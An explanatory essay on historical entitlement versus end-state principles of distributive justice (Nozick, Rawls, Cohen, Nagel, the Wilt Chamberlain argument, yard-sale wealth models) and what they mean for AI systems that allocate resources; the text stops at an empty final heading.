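# Historical entitlement and end-state principles of distributive justice for AI systems that reallocate resources

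## What is the difference between judging a distribution by its history and judging it by its shape?

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with who should have what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* defines the topic as the arguments about which social frameworks, and which resulting shares of benefits and burdens, are morally preferable. Philosophers have proposed many rules for settling those arguments, and nearly all of them involve a disagreement about whether it matters how people came to have what they have, or only how much each person ends up with. Robert Nozick introduced the usual terms for this disagreement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and later writers have mostly kept them, even those who think he muddled them.

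Ana and Ben hold 5 coins each. A day later, Ana holds 7 and Ben holds 3. Ben may have given Ana 2 coins as a present, or she may have taken them from his coat while he slept. Someone who counted the coins on the second day could not tell which had happened. Some people will want to know how Ana got the coins before they decide whether the second day's distribution is just. Others will decide from the count alone, perhaps because 7 and 3 is less equal than 5 and 5.

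### Holdings, histories and end states

In Nozick's vocabulary, the coins are *holdings*, which are things a person controls, such as money, land, shares or computing time. A person can control something without having a right to it. The 2 coins from the coat are among Ana's holdings, but whether she has any right to them is in dispute.

Under a *historical principle*, the justice of a distribution depends at least partly on the past actions that produced it. People often think about property this way. In *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Vallentyne (2011) gives the example of a car, which he has a right to if he bought it from its rightful owner but not if he stole it from that owner.

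An *end-state principle* makes justice depend only on who has how much, whether at one time or over a series of times. There is a simple test for one. Write the distribution down as a table of names and amounts, and see whether the table is enough to reach a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with three possible distributions of income among three people (the totals are added here):

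| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total income picks D2, while someone who wants incomes to be as equal as possible, or the lowest income to be as high as possible, picks D1. None of them needs any further facts to choose. The encyclopedia entry then adds that in D2, B has enslaved A and employs C as overseer. In D1, A is partly free, but B and C still exploit A like a slave for one week a month. In D3, A is free. Few people who learned this would still choose D2.

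The example shows that a table of incomes leaves out something important, but it is weaker evidence that the missing thing is history, since slavery is a present relation between A and B as well as a past wrong. Someone who cares about total welfare can reply that the table should have recorded welfare instead, and that A's welfare in D2 is surely dreadful. Defenders of John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was Nozick's chief target, can reply that Rawls ranks equal basic liberties above any question of income, so his theory excludes D2 before anyone compares the numbers. The coins are a cleaner test because Ana and Ben are both free on the second day and the amounts are the same in both histories.

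### Snapshots and swapped places

Nozick had a separate name, *current time-slice principles*, for principles that apply to a distribution at a single moment. Schmidtz (2006) writes in *Nozick* that under these principles it does not matter to whom the outcomes attach. Suppose Ana and Ben swap places, so that Ben has 7 coins and Ana has 3. One person still has 7 and the other has 3, so anyone applying a time-slice principle must call the two distributions equally just, even if somebody forced the swap at gunpoint.

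Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, do care who gets the coins. If Ana is ill and needs to buy medicine, 7 coins do more good for her than for Ben. But utilitarians don't mind how welfare itself is distributed, so they consider a world in which Ana's life goes well and Ben's goes badly neither better nor worse than the reverse with the same total welfare.

Some end-state principles compare people's whole lifetimes rather than a snapshot of one moment. Schmidtz imagines two families, the Smiths and the Joneses, with the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses are three years older and started three years earlier, so they get each seniority raise three years before the Smiths do. A snapshot taken while the raises continue shows the Joneses ahead. But if both careers run the same course, the families' lifetime incomes are equal, and an egalitarian who compares lifetimes has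 no objection.

An egalitarian who consults old payslips is still not applying a historical principle in Nozick's sense. The principle requires only a record of how much each person had over time, not of how they came to have it. If Ana goes from 5 to 7 and Ben goes from 5 to 3, the record is the same whether he gave her the 2 or she stole it.

### Patterns, and the grid

A *patterned principle* makes shares vary with some feature of persons, such as need, effort or merit. Nobody can apply one from an income table alone, because the table does not list how needy or how hard-working each person is. Some of these features lie in the past (the hours Ben worked last month) and some in the present (the medicine Ana needs tonight). So a principle can be historical or not, and it can be patterned or not, which gives four boxes:

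| | Patterned: shares follow a feature of persons | Unpatterned: shares follow no such feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Historical** | Desert: pay in proportion to past effort | Entitlement: people keep what they got by just steps |
| **Not historical** | Need: to each according to present need | Utilitarianism: whatever gives the largest total welfare |

Like utilitarianism, equality and Rawls's rule about the worst-off are end-state principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on its shape. Under the entitlement theory, it depends on how people came to have what they hold. In a society that followed that theory, some people would be rich because they worked and others because they inherited money or won a bet, so no single feature of people would explain who had what.

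Partway through his chapter on distributive justice, Nozick widens the word "pattern" to cover end-state principles as well, so that equality and the largest total also count as patterned. In this wider sense, three of the four boxes hold patterned principles, and entitlement is the only unpatterned one. His best-known argument, that free exchange upsets patterns, uses the wider sense. Some work on machine learning does too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) counts egalitarianism among its "patterns of justice" and turns each pattern into a mathematical constraint on how a decision system distributes utility between groups.

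Specialists have criticized the grid. Schmidtz finds that Nozick's two categories, historical and patterned, become three or perhaps four that are hard to distinguish. Vallentyne calls the distinctions "somewhat confused and not very useful". He would ask instead whether a theory is purely procedural, meaning that it derives the justice of a distribution entirely from a just starting point and just steps taken from it. *Starting-gate* principles support his criticism. Under these principles, everyone gets equal shares on the first day and can then trade as they like. They fit none of the grid's categories well, because an end-state rule sets the first day's shares and procedure governs everything afterwards. The grid's one modest use is to sort principles by the information a person or machine needs to apply them.

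### The main theories

Under Nozick's entitlement theory, a distribution is just if everyone has a right to what they hold. People gain such rights by just acquisition, just transfer or the correction of past wrongs. Ana may keep the 2 coins if Ben gave them to her but must return them if she stole them.

Utilitarians favour the distribution that produces the most total welfare. They value coins only as a means to welfare, so they compare how much 2 more coins would help Ana with how much the loss would hurt Ben.

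Strict egalitarians hold that everyone should have the same level of material goods. For them, a split of 7 and 3 departs from equality whichever history produced it.

Rawls's *difference principle* permits inequalities as long as they make the worst-off better off than they would be under strict equality. Rawls meant it for designing a society's basic institutions, such as its tax system, and it is poorly suited to judging a single gift between two people.

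Desert theorists hold that people should get what they deserve because of some fact about them, usually their contribution, their effort or the costs they bore in working. What a person deserves can differ from what they are entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who catches a criminal by accident and is entitled to the reward without deserving it.

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are just only when they result from people's choices or from other things people are responsible for. On this view, Ben has no claim to compensation if he has less because he chose to give a gift, but he does if he had the bad luck to be robbed while he slept.

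Utilitarians and egalitarians can still object to theft. A utilitarian can object that victims suffer, neighbours buy locks, and people work less when they expect to lose what they earn. An egalitarian can condemn Ana's act while judging the resulting distribution by its numbers. Their disagreement with Nozick becomes clear when the theft has no side effects. Suppose Ben believes he lost the coins down a drain, nobody ever learns otherwise, and Ana is no more likely to steal again. The utilitarian would then return the 2 coins only if they would do Ben more good than they do Ana, whereas on the entitlement theory the coins are still Ben's.

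### Why the question arises for AI

People already use software to decide who gets what. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) lists assigning public housing, sharing a cluster's computing resources and dividing an estate among heirs as standard allocation problems. It also notes that researchers are exploring systems built on large language models for high-stakes work such as medical triage, and that no single criterion of fairness is universally accepted. Somebody still has to choose one, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats the choice of criteria for an AI allocator as a judgment about justice, not merely a technical setting.

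A human executor dividing an estate can notice that a painting was on loan, call the lender and change the plan without having stated a general rule about loans. A program that allocates goods needs an explicit rule, or a trained substitute for one, and a defined set of facts to apply it to. If those facts are names and current balances, the program can follow an end-state rule but not a historical one, even if its designers intended it to follow a historical one.

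Many AI designs score outcomes with a single *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility works out the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's number and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest sum. Economists call a function that scores distributions of income or well-being a *social welfare function*. They also use "utility" for how well off one person is, which is easy to confuse with the score for a whole outcome, so a social welfare function often takes several people's utilities as its inputs.

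Suppose an allocator's utility function is minus the gap between Ana's coins and Ben's, so a 5–5 distribution scores 0 and 7–3 scores −4. If they start with 5 coins each and Ana ends up with 7, the allocator will move 2 coins back to Ben whether she stole them or he gave them to her, because the function takes only the final counts as input. This happens to be what the entitlement theory requires if she stole the coins, but it undoes Ben's gift if he gave them to her.

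Utility functions also face broader objections. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, implicitly assumes that researchers can infer a reward function from people's behaviour and have machines maximise it, and it urges the field to take the weaknesses of that approach seriously. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody can specify a complete utility function for an open-ended environment, because there are too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to map and evaluate. Those objections concern scale and the nature of values, but the problem with Ana and Ben arises with only two people and ten coins. More computing power would not solve it, because the function lacks an input that records what happened.

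Researchers can leave out the history of a distribution even when they set out to include Nozick. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of language-model agents divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgical slots among eight hospital patients over three rounds of debate. Their design called for one agent in each pair to draw on a philosophical text, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* for the utilitarian framework or Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* for the libertarian one. They also wrote a scoring formula for each of six ethical frameworks, and every formula scores the final allocation, sometimes using facts about the patients.

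The formula for the libertarian framework is the variance of need satisfaction. It measures how widely the fraction of clinical needs met varies from patient to patient, and a lower score is better. This is a measure of equality, and the paper's appendix calls the same formula "Egalitarian Variance". Applied to the coins, it gives 7–3 a score of 4 under either history and 5–5 a score of 0, the best possible, so an agent that minimized the score would take back Ben's present.

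Chaki and colleagues tabulate results only for agents aligned to the other five frameworks, so no finding about libertarian agents depends on the mismatch. A better formula alone would not have fixed it, because the patient profiles list such things as age, condition, social class, citizenship and chance of survival, but not who has a prior claim to a bed or a ventilator.

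## What does the entitlement theory say, and what supports it?

To list who has a prior claim to a ventilator, a hospital would first need an account of what gives anyone a prior claim to anything. Nozick's account has three principles. The principle of *justice in acquisition* covers how a thing that nobody holds can become someone's. The principle of *justice in transfer* covers how a holding can pass from one person to another, and how a person can give it up so that nobody holds it. The principle of *rectification* covers what people should do after someone breaks the rules of acquisition or transfer.

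For a wholly just world, in which nobody had ever broken those rules, Nozick defines entitlement roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who takes an unheld thing in the way that justice in acquisition allows is entitled to it.
2. Anyone who receives a thing in the way that justice in transfer allows, from a person entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. Nobody is entitled to anything except through repeated use of these two rules.

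Logicians call this an inductive definition. It gives some basic cases and a way of getting new cases from old ones, and it excludes everything else. The definition of "ancestor" can work the same way: your parents are your ancestors, the parents of your ancestors are your ancestors, and nobody else is.

To find out whether Ana is entitled to her bicycle, you ask whom she got it from, whom that person got it from, and so on back to the first owner. If any step was unjust, the people who got the bicycle later are not entitled to it. For example, if a thief sold it to a dealer who sold it to Ana, she is not entitled to it, even if she paid honestly. Because injustices like theft do happen, a person can also be entitled to something they received as rectification for one. Whether a whole distribution is just depends entirely on whether each person is entitled to what they hold.

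### Just steps and valid steps

Nozick compares just transfers with valid inferences. A valid inference from true premises always leads to a true conclusion, and in the same way, just transfers from a just distribution always lead to another just distribution. If the 5–5 split of the coins was just, so is the 7–3 split that Ben's gift produced.

He also points out that the comparison fails in one respect. A statement is true if someone *could* validly derive it from true premises, even if nobody ever has, but the fact that people could have reached a distribution by just steps doesn't make it just. A thief's victims could have given him the goods, but they didn't, so he has no right to them. Starting from 5–5, Ana and Ben could reach every possible split of the ten coins by gifts alone, so a program has to check how they actually reached a split. If it checked only whether a just route existed,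 it would approve the result of any theft between them.

It also needs a way to tell which steps are just. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher and persistent critic of Nozick, took a just step to be any step free of injustice, but he also devised a case that challenges this view. D's rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill into C's kitchen, and C innocently mistakes it for one he lost long ago. Nobody has stolen anything or lied, so on this view the pin now belongs to C, which is hard to believe.

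Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick, replies that Cohen has misread the theory. A step must be of a kind that confers title, not merely one that avoids injustice. A pin's rolling down a hill doesn't confer title, because D never knowingly and willingly passed the pin on. This answers the example, but Mack grants that the example shows how little Nozick says about which steps confer title, or why they do.

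### The missing contents

Nozick calls each of his principles a "complicated truth" and declines to formulate any of them. He mostly asks questions about rectification, such as how far back one must go and what the beneficiaries of an old wrong owe, and says he knows of no thorough treatment of it. Mack thinks Nozick relies on his readers' intuitions for the rest. Most readers will agree, for example, that nobody comes to own a thing by wanting it or concentrating hard on it.

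The inductive definition is easy to code as a short function that traces a chain of owners backward. But at each link the function has to test whether the acquisition or transfer was just, and Nozick doesn't give the programmer a test for either.

Suppose a billing error on a shared computing cluster moves 100 hours of D's processor time into C's account, and C assumes it is an overdue refund. A transfer test that rejects only force, theft and fraud would leave the hours with C, while one that accepts only what the previous holder knowingly authorized would return them to D. A programmer could in good faith describe either test as an implementation of Nozick's theory. Mack's reply to Cohen supports requiring authorization, but it does not settle how much D must have understood, or whether consent counts when D was desperate.

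Nozick left "placeholders" in the transfer principle for the conventions of each society. A programmer who filled them with local law would usually include redistributive taxes, which Nozick thinks violate people's rights. Someone would need the missing principle to separate the laws that spell out just transfer from the laws that breach it.

### Separate persons

Nozick's argument for entitlements of this kind begins from an idea he shares with Rawls. A person may sensibly put up with a painful operation to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person gets the pain and the relief. But when Ana suffers so that Ben can gain more than she loses, she gets no later gain to make up for her loss. Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons*. Nozick infers from it that nobody may sacrifice one person for an overall social good, since there is no social being who enjoys that good.

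Mack thinks Nozick makes things too easy for himself here. A utilitarian need not believe in a social being and can instead hold that it is always rational to reduce total suffering, with the operation being the case in which only one person is involved. Nozick therefore has to argue that burdens and benefits add up only within a life. He also has to show that imposing a sacrifice on Ana for Ben's sake wrongs her, which does not follow even if she has no reason to make the sacrifice herself. Mack finds suggestive material for that step in Nozick, but no compelling case. A reviewer of *Rights Angles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says more bluntly that Rawls and Nozick merely invoke the phrase, whereas Loren Lomasky argues for it from how people's commitments and projects help make them the individuals they are.

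Rawls also started from the separateness of persons but built a redistributive theory on it, so the idea does not single out Nozick's theory either. Schmidtz's *History and Pattern* (2005) attributes the difference to how the two men interpret the idea. Nozick accepts Rawls's view that the natural distribution of talent is morally arbitrary, but denies that this makes it unjust.

Schmidtz (2024) sides with Nozick in *My Dinner with Nozick*. He argues that Rawls treats people as separate when they consume slices of a pie but not when they bake it, and that theorists who ask how to slice the pie seldom ask what makes it theirs to slice. This is probably the best argument for the entitlement theory, because it explains why someone who cares about the separateness of persons should also care about how goods came to exist. It is less helpful when many people baked the pie, because the fact that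 they are separate people doesn't show how much of it each of them made.

### Rights as side constraints

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each agent may do, rather than as a requirement that everyone maximize overall respect for rights. On this view, Ana may not kill Ben even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three people. Nor may she steal from Ben to prevent three thefts by someone else.

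This can look paradoxical, because three killings are surely worse than one. Mack answers that the paradox arises only for people who think that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that bad results add up across persons. Nozick has already rejected adding them up this way. So the case for side constraints can be no stronger than the case for the separateness of persons, and that case was incomplete.

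Nozick also wavers on how firm the constraints are. He leaves open whether people may break them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". In his chapter on risk, he sometimes lets people cross someone's boundaries without consent if they pay full compensation, but in his chapter on distributive justice he treats consent as essential. Lawyers call the first approach a *liability rule* and the second a *property rule*. Under a liability rule, Ana may take Ben's umbrella without asking if she leaves him enough money to be no worse off, whereas under a property rule she needs his consent.

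Under a liability rule, an allocator could move people's holdings without their consent as long as it compensated them, while under a property rule it would need the holder's agreement to move any of them. Mack notes that the liability rule would even let Nozick's minimal state, which does not tax anyone, collect taxes for police protection, provided the protection compensated each taxpayer for the loss.

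### Production and taxes

Many theories of justice complete the phrase "to each according to his ___". Conversable Economist's *From Each to Each According to What* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Nozick objects that people who try to fill this blank treat production and distribution as separate issues. In his view, if Ana buys flour and bakes a loaf, who should get it is not an open question. He writes that things "come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them".

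Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, calls this "relevantly false". People make things from materials that already exist. The flour in Ana's loaf came from wheat grown in a field that once had no owner. So the loaf is hers only if somebody took the field justly, which critics of private property doubt. (Nozick does require that such takings leave others no worse off, a condition called the Lockean proviso.) Nozick's remark still counts against dividing up goods without considering who made them. The makers have a claim that needs an answer, though that claim is weaker than a title.

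Nozick argues that taxing away the earnings from N hours of work is like taking N hours from the worker. Most people would object if the state made everyone work five extra hours a week for the needy, so he asks why they accept a tax of five hours' pay. One reply is that a taxpayer has more choice than a forced labourer, and can avoid some taxes by earning only enough for basic needs. Nozick answers that other people have still deliberately limited the taxpayer's options by threatening force.

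Nozick then compares a man who enjoys sunsets, which are free, with a man who enjoys films and works longer to pay for tickets. He asks why the state may seize the money the film-goer gave up leisure to earn if it may not seize the first man's leisure to help the needy. He concludes that people who can decide what purposes your work serves have become part-owners of you.

Philosophers usually call this *self-ownership*, the idea that people have the sort of rights over their own bodies and labour that owners have over things. Many commentators treat it as the foundation of Nozick's theory, but Brennan and van der Vossen (2017), in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*, find the term only once in Nozick's book and read the idea as a conclusion. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, grants that the idea has considerable intuitive strength but thinks Nozick hardly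 argues for it.

The tax argument concerns pay for work and has little bearing on inheritance taxes, because the heir has worked no hours for the money. It also assumes that all of a worker's pay belonged to the worker before tax. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel deny this in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). They argue that there would be very little income without government and the taxes that support it, so they regard pre-tax income as an accounting fiction to which nobody has a prior right.

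Brennan and van der Vossen reply that this argument proves too much. Without government people might live 25 years instead of 85, so by the same reasoning they would have no prior right to most of their time, and the state could conscript their labour. Murphy and Nagel would say that some freedoms lie at the core of the self and that untaxed contracts are not among them. Brennan and van der Vossen point out that the dispute is then about which freedoms are basic, and that dependence on government does not settle it. They seem to be right, but Nozick then needs a separate argument that keeping one's full pay is a basic freedom.

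### Nagel's charge

In his 1975 review "Libertarianism Without Foundations", Nagel objected more generally that Nozick starts from an unargued premise, that individuals have certain inviolable rights. He thought hardly anyone would accept this premise without already accepting the conclusion. *Nozick, Libertarianism and Rights* answers that the interest in Nozick's book suggests otherwise. That interest is evidence that the premise appeals to people, but not that it is true. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, an early and sympathetic review in a libertarian magazine, also observed that Nozick bypasses questions about the source and foundations of rights, and Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of their moral basis.

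Brennan and van der Vossen think that Nagel mistook the structure of Nozick's book. Its first part assumes strong rights because Nozick is addressing anarchists who already believe in them. In the second part, he attacks the arguments for a larger state one at a time, often by applying them to private life. For example, he responds to the claim that people should have a say in whatever affects them by asking whether a woman's four suitors should get a vote on whom she marries. This is a fair account of much of the book, but even if every known argument for redistribution failed, that would not show which acquisitions and transfers create entitlements.

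Nagel later wrote the foreword to a new edition of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*, he called the idea of rights as side constraints fundamentally important but still did not accept an unlimited natural right to acquire and dispose of property. The blog's author, Mark Friedman, asks why Nagel would protect people's mental autonomy but not their decisions about their own resources. One possible answer is that holding an opinion does not use up anything others need, while holding land does. Someone can therefore accept side constraints against killing and censorship and still doubt that any such constraint protects a large estate.

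### Nozick's later views

Nozick never replied to his critics or developed the theory further, so his later books do not contain the missing principles. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he seemed to reject at least part of the theory. In a 2001 interview he called the rumours that he had deviated from libertarianism "much exaggerated". In *Invariances*, published the same year, he held that a society should enforce only an ethics of respect, which consists of negative rights.

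Nozick had told Schmidtz much the same over dinner in December 1999, and had explained the origin of the rumours. In his youth he could not see why a libertarian would stop people from selling themselves into slavery. He later decided that a nation might respect someone's freedom by enforcing such a contract but could not *stand for* freedom while doing so, and that its courts should therefore refuse. This puts a definite limit on which contracts a state should enforce, but Nozick reached it by asking what a law symbolizes, and it does not follow from the inductive definition.

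## Does free exchange undo every favoured pattern?

Nozick did not expect egalitarians to accept his inductive definition without further reasons, so his best-known argument lets the reader choose the starting distribution. This distribution, which he calls D1, may give everyone an equal share, or follow need, effort or anything else the reader favours. Nozick grants, for the sake of argument, that it is just.

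In Nozick's chapter, the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to his team's home games. Fans drop the 25 cents into a separate box with his name on it. One million fans come during the season, so Chamberlain ends it with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2 and asks what could be unjust about it.

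### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. Everyone is entitled to what they hold under D1.
2. A person who is entitled to something may give it away or exchange it.
3. Each fan freely chose to pay, and could have spent the money on sweets, the cinema or a left-wing magazine.
4. People who stayed at home still have the shares they had under D1, so they have no complaint of justice.
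5. Whatever arises from a just distribution by just steps is just.

It follows that D2 is just, although it no longer fits the pattern that led the reader to favour D1. This is the *preservation claim*. Nozick's *interference claim* is that nobody can keep a pattern in place without continually interfering in people's lives. A government that wanted to keep D1 would have to stop the fans from paying or keep taking the money back from Chamberlain. A person can accept one claim without the other. For example, an egalitarian might think D2 unjust and still admit that preventing it would take a lot of policing.

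Course notes from Pomona College present Nozick as arguing that every rival theory must forbid people to pay to watch basketball, and object that only a very strict egalitarianism would do so. The objection is correct, but Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that Nozick argued this. On Mack's reading, the pattern theorist lets the fans pay, which produces D2, and then finds that a third distribution would fit the pattern better, perhaps because $250,000 held by one man is easier to redistribute than a million separate quarters. So the government moves the money, people spend it as they like, and the government has to move it again. Each time, it overrides people's choices about holdings it had declared just. Mack quotes Hillel Steiner's remark that such theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

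How often the government must step in depends on how closely it wants to follow the pattern. It could correct holdings once a year. Nozick asks why, in that case, it should let people keep the money at all instead of confiscating it immediately. The answer is that people benefit from having $250,000 for a year, just as they benefit from borrowing a library book for three weeks, which is long enough to read it.

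### The instability conjecture

Nozick thought that free choices would overturn any pattern with an egalitarian component, but he saw that some very weak patterns might survive. One candidate was Pareto optimality, which holds when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Free exchange tends to produce it, since people keep trading as long as both sides gain. He therefore conjectured that any pattern is either unstable or already satisfied by the entitlement system. He suggested that someone describe the interesting patterns precisely and prove a theorem about them, but did not do it himself.

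If "unstable" means only that free choices *could* break a pattern, the conjecture is close to a truth of logic. Suppose Ana and Ben have five coins each and can give each other any number of them. No gift can break the pattern "nobody has fewer than 0 coins". A gift of 3 breaks the pattern "nobody has fewer than 3", but a gift of 2 does not. Any pattern that the coins satisfy at the start must be one that some series of gifts can break or one that none can. The conjecture becomes interesting only as a prediction that people *will* break the pattern, often and by a lot. The example also shows that patterns differ in how much interference they need. Any one-way gift upsets equality, whereas a floor of 3 coins requires action only when somebody has fewer than 3.

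### People who never bought a ticket

Cohen (2009), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, rejects the premise that people who don't pay to watch Chamberlain play have nothing to complain about. They have as much money as before, but what they can do with it depends partly on how much other people have. If everyone has the same amount, anyone might buy the only house by the river, but once Chamberlain is rich he can outbid them all. Large holdings can also give their owners power over others.

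Cohen counts later generations among the people affected. The fans' children may grow up in a society divided into rich and poor, though none of them bought a ticket. He adds that the fans decided whether to pay 25 cents for a game without considering whether they wanted a society in which one man had so much. Egalitarians among them might have kept their money if they had thought about that.

But a single season gives Chamberlain little power. Suppose there are a million people, all fans, each with $10,000 under D1. At the end Chamberlain has about 26 times as much as any of them, but less than 0.003 per cent of the total. Cohen's objection depends on many such seasons, and probably on inheritance as well. It must also distinguish domination from ordinary competition, because almost any purchase changes what other people's money will buy, and most people don't think a newcomer who outbids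 them for a house has done them an injustice. Power over others is a reasonable criterion, but it supports a limit on very large fortunes rather than a return to equal shares.

### What the fans owned

In his 1975 review, Nagel attacks the first two premises together. Nozick lets the reader choose how much each person holds under D1, but he then assumes that people own their shares outright and may transfer them free of any further claim. Nagel replies that an egalitarian would never have granted such rights. People under D1 would have qualified rights to spend and exchange money, subject to taxes that preserve the main features of the pattern. On this view, the taxes don't violate anyone's rights, because those rights were limited from the start.

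Nagel's doubts concern property, and he takes some other rights very seriously. According to the libertarian Mises Institute, he would rather face a significantly higher chance of being murdered than lose his right not to be murdered. In another article, the Institute concedes that it is no answer to Nagel to say that people who dislike an egalitarian society could leave with their property, since he denies that the property is theirs independently of society.

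Nagel's point seems to defeat Nozick's argument for the preservation claim. Nozick promised to start from the reader's favourite distribution, and he cannot keep that promise if he adds a kind of ownership that the reader rejects. But Nagel's point doesn't show that qualified ownership is the right kind. An egalitarian still has to explain what people may do with their shares, and if the pattern is very strict, they may do little. For example, they could buy sweets, but not so many from one shop that its owner became rich.

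### Taxes that everyone knows about in advance

Rawls applies his principles to the basic structure, which *The Basic Structure as Subject* defines as the way the major social institutions fit together into one system, assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape how people divide the advantages of cooperation. Legislators choose institutions, including taxes, that will raise the lifetime prospects of the worst-off, and people then earn and spend as they please within them. Rawls does not propose continually inspecting people's holdings and moving money to the poorest.

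If those institutions include a tax of 70 per cent on large windfalls, Chamberlain owes $175,000 and keeps $75,000. Rawls holds that such taxes are "all in principle foreseeable", so Chamberlain signed his contract knowing what he would keep, and his just claim was only to the $75,000. If the government shared the tax equally among the million fans, each would get back 17.5 cents and so would have paid 7.5 cents overall. Rawls compares such rules to the draft in professional sport, which keeps the league competitive by giving the weakest teams first pick of the new players, and which nobody regards as an interruption of the games.

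Mack replies that the basic structure cannot stay fixed. Preferences, needs, skills and opportunities change without notice, and a tax system that did the most for the worst-off ten years ago may not do so now. Legislators who pursue that aim must therefore keep revising the rules, and each revision may take something that people earned under the old ones. Rawls accepts that adjustments to the basic structure "are always necessary".

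How damaging this is depends on when people learn of a change. If legislators raise the rate to 80 per cent before Chamberlain signs, he can ask for more than 25 cents or take another job. If they raise it after the season and apply it to money he has already earned, they take $25,000 that he was legally entitled to keep when he earned it. Rawls can rule out such retroactive changes. Mack could demand that the rules never change, but hardly any legal system meets that standard. Even under fixed rules, a player who has trained for fifteen years can lose his expected income because fans come to prefer football. Mack's rejoinder does show that foreseeability comes in degrees, since a right to keep 30 per cent until the rate changes is worth less if the rate changes every year.

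### Fair trades and growing fortunes

Rawls has another reason to regulate the basic structure, which is that he thinks many separate agreements, each of them fair, can over a long period concentrate wealth in a few hands and so destroy the conditions under which later agreements are free and fair. Physicists who study economic inequality have found a simple process that works this way, called the *yard-sale model*. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) credits it to Chakraborti, who proposed it in 2002.

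In the rule from *Nonlinear redistribution of wealth from a stochastic approach* (2020), two people picked at random stake a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth, and a fair coin decides who wins it. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains why the stake depends on the poorer person's wealth. If each person staked a fraction of their own wealth, rich people would risk far more than they could gain, and nobody seeking a profit would trade with a poorer person on those terms.

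Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 coins each and stake a fifth of the poorer one's wealth on every trade. They alternate wins, starting with Ana, so their luck is as even as possible. The first stake is 20 coins, which leaves Ana with 120 and Ben with 80. The second is only 16, because Ben is now poorer, so his win brings him back to only 96. Each pair of trades multiplies Ben's wealth by 0.8 and then by 1.2, so he loses 4 per cent overall. The last column of the table shows the same run with a 1 per cent tax on each person's wealth after every trade and the revenue split equally between them.

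| Trades | No tax: Ana / Ben | With the 1% tax: Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 1 | 120 / 80 | 119.8 / 80.2 |
| 2 | 104 / 96 | 103.7 / 96.3 |
| 20 | 133.5 / 66.5 | 128.7 / 71.3 |
| 200 | 198.3 / 1.7 | 162.8 / 37.2 |

After 200 trades without the tax, Ben has almost nothing, even though he has won exactly half of them. With the tax, he never falls below about 30 coins, however long they keep trading in this order. In a real run, the coin flips would produce streaks and Ben might overtake Ana for a while, but whoever was poorer would tend to get poorer still. At these stakes, the poorer trader would have to win about 55 per cent of the trades to avoid that.

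Mathematical work on large populations confirms the result. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) proves that the Gini coefficient can only rise in the basic model. This coefficient measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). *The Kinetics of Wealth and the Origin of the Pareto Law* (2012) finds that all but a vanishingly small fraction of people end up with nothing. When taxation and redistribution are added, the distribution settles into a stable shape similar to those of real economies.

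A small tax is not always enough. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* describes an extended model in which the coin favours the richer trader, as it might if rich people got better advice or cheaper loans. The tipping point comes where redistribution is as strong as this advantage. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) reports that when redistribution is weaker than that, wealth still condenses, meaning that a finite share of it collects in a vanishingly small group. This lends some support to Mack, because a tax rate that worked when the advantage was slight would fail if the advantage grew, and legislators would have to change it.

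The models leave out a great deal. In the basic version total wealth never changes, so one trader's gain is always the other's loss. Chamberlain's fans give up 25 cents to see a game they think is worth the price, but a count of money alone leaves out the game's value to them. Researchers have had to add production, debt, saving, aversion to risk and rational behaviour one at a time. A rational Ben would surely stop trading long before the 200th round. The outcome also depends on who trades with whom. The 2025 paper cites a proof by Börgers and Greengard that, on many networks, wealth collects around several rich traders, no two of whom are neighbours, rather than in one place.

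*Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) regards total condensation as unrealistic but says that the model with a redistributed tax fits the data very well. Fitting the overall distribution of wealth is weak evidence about its causes, though, because differences in skill or inheritance could produce a similar distribution.

The models show that great inequality can arise without theft, fraud or differences in talent, as Rawls worried it could. They also confirm the prediction in Nozick's conjecture, because equality does not last. But they neither support nor refute the preservation claim. If every trade was just and Ana owned her coins outright, Nozick would say that all 198 are hers. As for interference, the 1 per cent tax forbids no trade, and the collector needs to know only how much each person has. The tax keeps inequality within limits but is not designed to restore 100–100.

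### When a machine does the redistributing

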